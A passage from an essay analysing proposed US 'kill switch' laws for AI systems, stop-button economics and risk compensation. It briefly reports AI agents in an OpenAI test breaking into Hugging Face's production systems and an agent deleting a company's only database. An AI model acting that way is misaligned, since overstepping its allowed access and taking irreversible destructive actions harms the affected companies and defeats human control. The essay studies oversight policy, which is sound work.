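An order based on the other three rows could come early enough to prevent harm if someone notices the incident, which is hardest when the system is concealing something. An ordinary mistake might not fit any of these rows either. The payment agent, for example, obeys its instructions, hides nothing, and pursues the goal its owner gave it, but does so badly.

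A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary intervene before damage occurs. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the secretary could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company uses only internally. The secretary would be acting on a forecast, and so would sometimes stop a harmless system.

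### Would the bill have covered Hugging Face?

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware and Anadolu Agency conclude that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an OpenAI test, probably wouldn't trigger the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies another obstacle, because the bill covers systems companies offer to others and the break-in involved a model OpenAI hadn't released.

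A lawyer for the government could argue that the test stopped being a test once the agents were inside another company's systems. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's production systems were not. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might have to decide. Sponsors who want to cover such cases could exclude a test only while it stays within its intended environment.

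The exclusion is a serious gap, because the model intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July also happened during tests. It may have been an accident of timing, since the sponsor's draft is dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. The draft's date also weakens the complaint in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

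Even without the exclusion, the reporting deadline would have been too late to help. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, 22 days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

### Where the bills stand

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the House bill on 23 July. By 19 October the bill had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and had not come to a vote, according to PRIA's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. Broadband Breakfast reports that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

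*US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) describes a separate Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced AI models sold in the US but let the companies decide whether to use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. Paul feared that an open-ended mandate could cover medical software and search engines, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of prescriptions.

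The outlook for AI legislation in 2027 is unclear. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control the next Congress and want AI legislation, but President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry. For now, the main federal arrangement is a voluntary accord that he and several technology executives signed in September, which relies largely on internal and external auditors.

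### The case for requiring a stop

A company has to build a stop before it needs one. Knight's staff could hardly have connected their $2 million limit to the trading system while the losses were mounting. Supporters can therefore argue for a mandate even though nobody knows which system will fail, or when. One advocacy group endorsed the House bill as a commonsense safeguard (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*).

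The cost may also be small compared with the loss that a stop can limit. Suppose a large developer spends $5 million a year on its shutdown systems, drills and on-call staff. Disconnecting Knight's system saved about $150 million on a cautious estimate, so one saving of that size every 30 years would cover the cost. For a developer that already has most of this equipment, even less frequent savings would be enough. These figures assume that the stop works and that false alarms cost little.

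A company might pay for this without a law if it bore all the harm itself, but often others bear some of it. If the same $5 million averted $20 million of expected harm a year, but only $3 million of that harm would have fallen on the company, the company would lose $2 million a year on the stop, while society as a whole would gain $15 million. Liability for damage could also correct this, but it helps little when victims can't identify the developer or the damage exceeds what the developer can pay.

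The case for requiring a stop button is weaker for companies that can already stop their systems. OpenAI's staff could have halted the ExploitGym test when they let it run on 27 June, so the company would not have had to do anything new to comply with such a requirement.

Requiring a stop button could still help where companies lack the ability to stop a system, as Perez found in a minority of incidents, or where they would otherwise lose it as their systems grow more complicated. It can also give the person on call some confidence that the button will work, though it won't make that person press it.

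### A false baseline, spare keys and checks that people can't perform

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a mandate could create a "false baseline of safety". Companies would do only what the government required, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This could happen if the standard is easy to meet and customers treat compliance as proof of safety. But a minimum standard would also require more of companies that would otherwise have done less. Which effect is larger depends on how many companies currently exceed the standard and whether they would cut back. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by publishing each company's measured stopping time, so that customers could compare companies on more than compliance.

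Thierer also doubts that the government could act quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion, and he worries that officials could abuse a kill switch over a communications technology. He is probably right about speed, given how the first trigger works. The risk of abuse is a reason to be careful about federal orders, but not a reason to oppose requiring companies to maintain their own stops, which is all Kennedy's bill does. The House bill would limit DHS to proportionate orders and allow companies to appeal to a court, but an order would stay in force while DHS reconsidered it. Damage limitation supports requiring a stop button more directly than it supports government control of one, because officials will usually learn of an incident after the company does.

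Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who once led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, argues that agents have tools and credentials they do not need. For example, a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which no stop button could have done.

Limits on access can also prevent more harm than a stop when harm accumulates. If the payment agent had needed a person's approval after every 20 payments, and the person had checked the names, the company would have sent 20 wrong payments instead of 160. But the agent needs permission to pay suppliers, so removing unnecessary access can't eliminate the risk. Lawmakers can require both access limits and a stop button, but if they must choose, they should often begin with access limits.

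Ben Green objects that oversight policies legitimise algorithms by relying on checks that people can't perform, even though the law expects them to. He would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

Much of the evidence behind Green's argument concerns people who review individual outputs, such as a judge who sees a defendant's risk score. Stopping a whole system can be easier. The clerk at the payment company couldn't have checked every invoice at the agent's speed, but needed to see only one misdirected payment to know that something was wrong. Green's objection still applies when the person has to recognise a subtle fault, or when the first sign of trouble is the deletion of the only database. His remedy suits stop buttons well. Before a company could cite the button as a safeguard, it would have to show how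 quickly its staff notice a fault and halt the system.

According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates considers a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports human-controlled kill switches for agents. Their positions are compatible, since monitoring detects the problem that a kill switch then ends.

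### How much extra risk cancels the benefit?

Thierer and Green both say that a stop button might make people less careful. The averted share can be used to test when the harm from this carelessness would outweigh the button's benefit.

Let E be the harm that a company's AI systems would be expected to cause in a year if nobody had a stop. Suppose that having one leads the company to take k times as much risk, for instance by running the systems more often or checking them less. Without any stopping, the expected harm would now be kE. The stop averts a share s of it, which leaves

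expected harm with the stop = k(1 − s)E

This is lower than E only if k(1 − s) is below 1, so k must be less than 1/(1 − s).

| Example | s | Expected harm rises if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the only copy of a database | 0 | 1 |
| Knight Capital's disconnection | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Payment agent halted at 9:16 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Slow agent with 10,000 payments, halted after ten minutes | 0.88 | 8.3 |

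If s is 0.6, a company could double its risk and still cause 20% less harm than before, but if s is near zero, any added risk increases the harm overall. The false-assurance objection is therefore strongest for single irreversible acts and rather weak for long runs of small, separate harms.

The company may also be wrong about s. Suppose it believes that its stop averts 88% of the harm from the slow agent, and therefore takes four times the risk. It expects harm to fall by about half, since 4 × 0.12 is 0.48. But if the bank's fraud desk would have blocked the payments after 20 minutes anyway, s is only 0.5, and the company has doubled the expected harm. It overestimated how long the payments would have continued without its stop, so it overrated the stop and took more risk.

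Another mistake is to assume that s stays the same when people take new kinds of risk. Suppose the payment agent would cause $100,000 of expected harm a year, which the stop reduces to $40,000. Reassured by the stop, the company also lets the agent manage its databases, which adds $70,000 a year of expected harm from deletions that no stop can avert. The total is now $110,000, more than before the company had a stop, even though k is only 1.7, well below the apparent limit of 2.5. The company should have set s to about 35%, the share of the new mixture of harms that the stop averts.

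The test does not measure whether the extra activity is worthwhile. A hospital that triples its use of a helpful system because it can stop the system may cause somewhat more harm in total but much more good. However, the patients who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed, and a company that takes more risk with other people's money has less reason to be cautious about k.

For a mandate, k should reflect only the change that the law causes. If a developer already has a stop and the law changes nothing else, k is 1 and s doesn't improve, so the law has no effect on harm. The worst outcome for the mandate would be if it led customers to trust every compliant system more, because k can then rise even though no system has become easier to stop.

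### What is known about k

Nobody seems to have measured k for AI systems. The most direct statement about it comes from Mark Beall, a supporter of the House bill, who argues in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, that a stop lets developers ship products faster and enter higher-stakes markets. He presents this as an advantage, and it may be one, but he is in effect predicting that k will be above 1. If developers released 50% more systems and the average system had twice as much at stake, k would be 3 and an s of 0.6 would no longer be enough.

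Older evidence from road safety is mixed. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as drivers without them. The aggressive driving apparently offset the brakes' safety benefit, so k(1 − s) was close to 1. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2003 study of US seat-belt laws found no significant evidence that wearing belts made people drive less carefully, and the belts saved lives.

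The comparison with AI is loose. A driver feels better brakes every day, but a company might forget about a stop button it has never pressed. Drivers also risk their own lives, which should make them more careful than a software company that risks misdirecting somebody else's payment. Even so, the two results are a good reason not to assume that k is either 1 or very large.

Researchers could estimate k by asking managers to set an agent's spending limit, its access to company data and the number of actions it may take before someone checks its work. Half the managers, chosen at random, would learn that the agent has a tested stop button. If they set a spending limit of $15,000 and the others set $10,000, with everything else equal, k would be roughly 1.5. Another group could also learn how long the stop takes and what it can't undo, which would show whether knowing these limits keeps k down.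 Managers may act differently in an experiment than under pressure to cut costs, so the researchers should also look at the permissions that real companies grant before and after they install a stop.

### What a mandate would have to specify

Lawmakers can't control k directly, but they can write requirements that raise s. The most neglected of these are requirements on detection time. The payment company took ten of its 16 minutes to notice the fault, and a law that covers only the button would not have shortened those ten minutes. A law could also require companies to plant errors, report how long they take to detect them, and set alarms on running totals.

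It makes more sense to set a stopping deadline for each system than a single deadline for all of them. The deadline is the amount of harm that is tolerable divided by the rate at which the system can do it. If a company may lose at most $120,000 before a fault ends, an agent that can lose $200 a second must be stopped within ten minutes, including the time it takes to detect the fault. An agent that can lose $2,000 a second must be stopped within one minute, which probably requires an automatic halt. Some systems can do intolerable harm in their first second, and by this calculation no stop will be fast enough for them.

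The House bill sets no maximum stopping time, though DHS could add one in its rules. The bill would require DHS to publish standards for shutting systems down, but these would be voluntary. A company would not violate the bill if it corrected a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a shutdown command could stay broken for four weeks without a violation. A mandate meant to limit damage would need a much shorter deadline for repairing the shutdown command, or a duty to restrict the system until the command works again.

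The stop must also reach everything that can continue the harm. The bill rightly includes suspending individual accounts, because a developer has less reason to hesitate if it can stop one customer's faulty agent without cutting off the others. Copies outside the developer's control are harder to stop. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Lieu thinks the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. A developer can't recall downloaded copies, so for these models the decision that matters is whether to publish the weights. For hosted agents, the law could require a list of the services and credentials each agent can use, so that whoever stops it knows what else to cut off.

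Irreversible acts need limits that apply before the stop. A mandate could require a delay or a second person's approval before an agent deletes records, publishes private data or makes a payment above a set amount. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act already contains a narrow rule of this kind. Nobody may act on a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as live face recognition, until at least two competent people have confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Perez's proposals for delayed actions and offline records would apply similar caution to far more systems.

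A law requiring a delay would have to be worded to cover every route by which an agent can act. If it required the delay only "in the user interface", it would not have applied to the PocketOS deletion, because the agent used the API.
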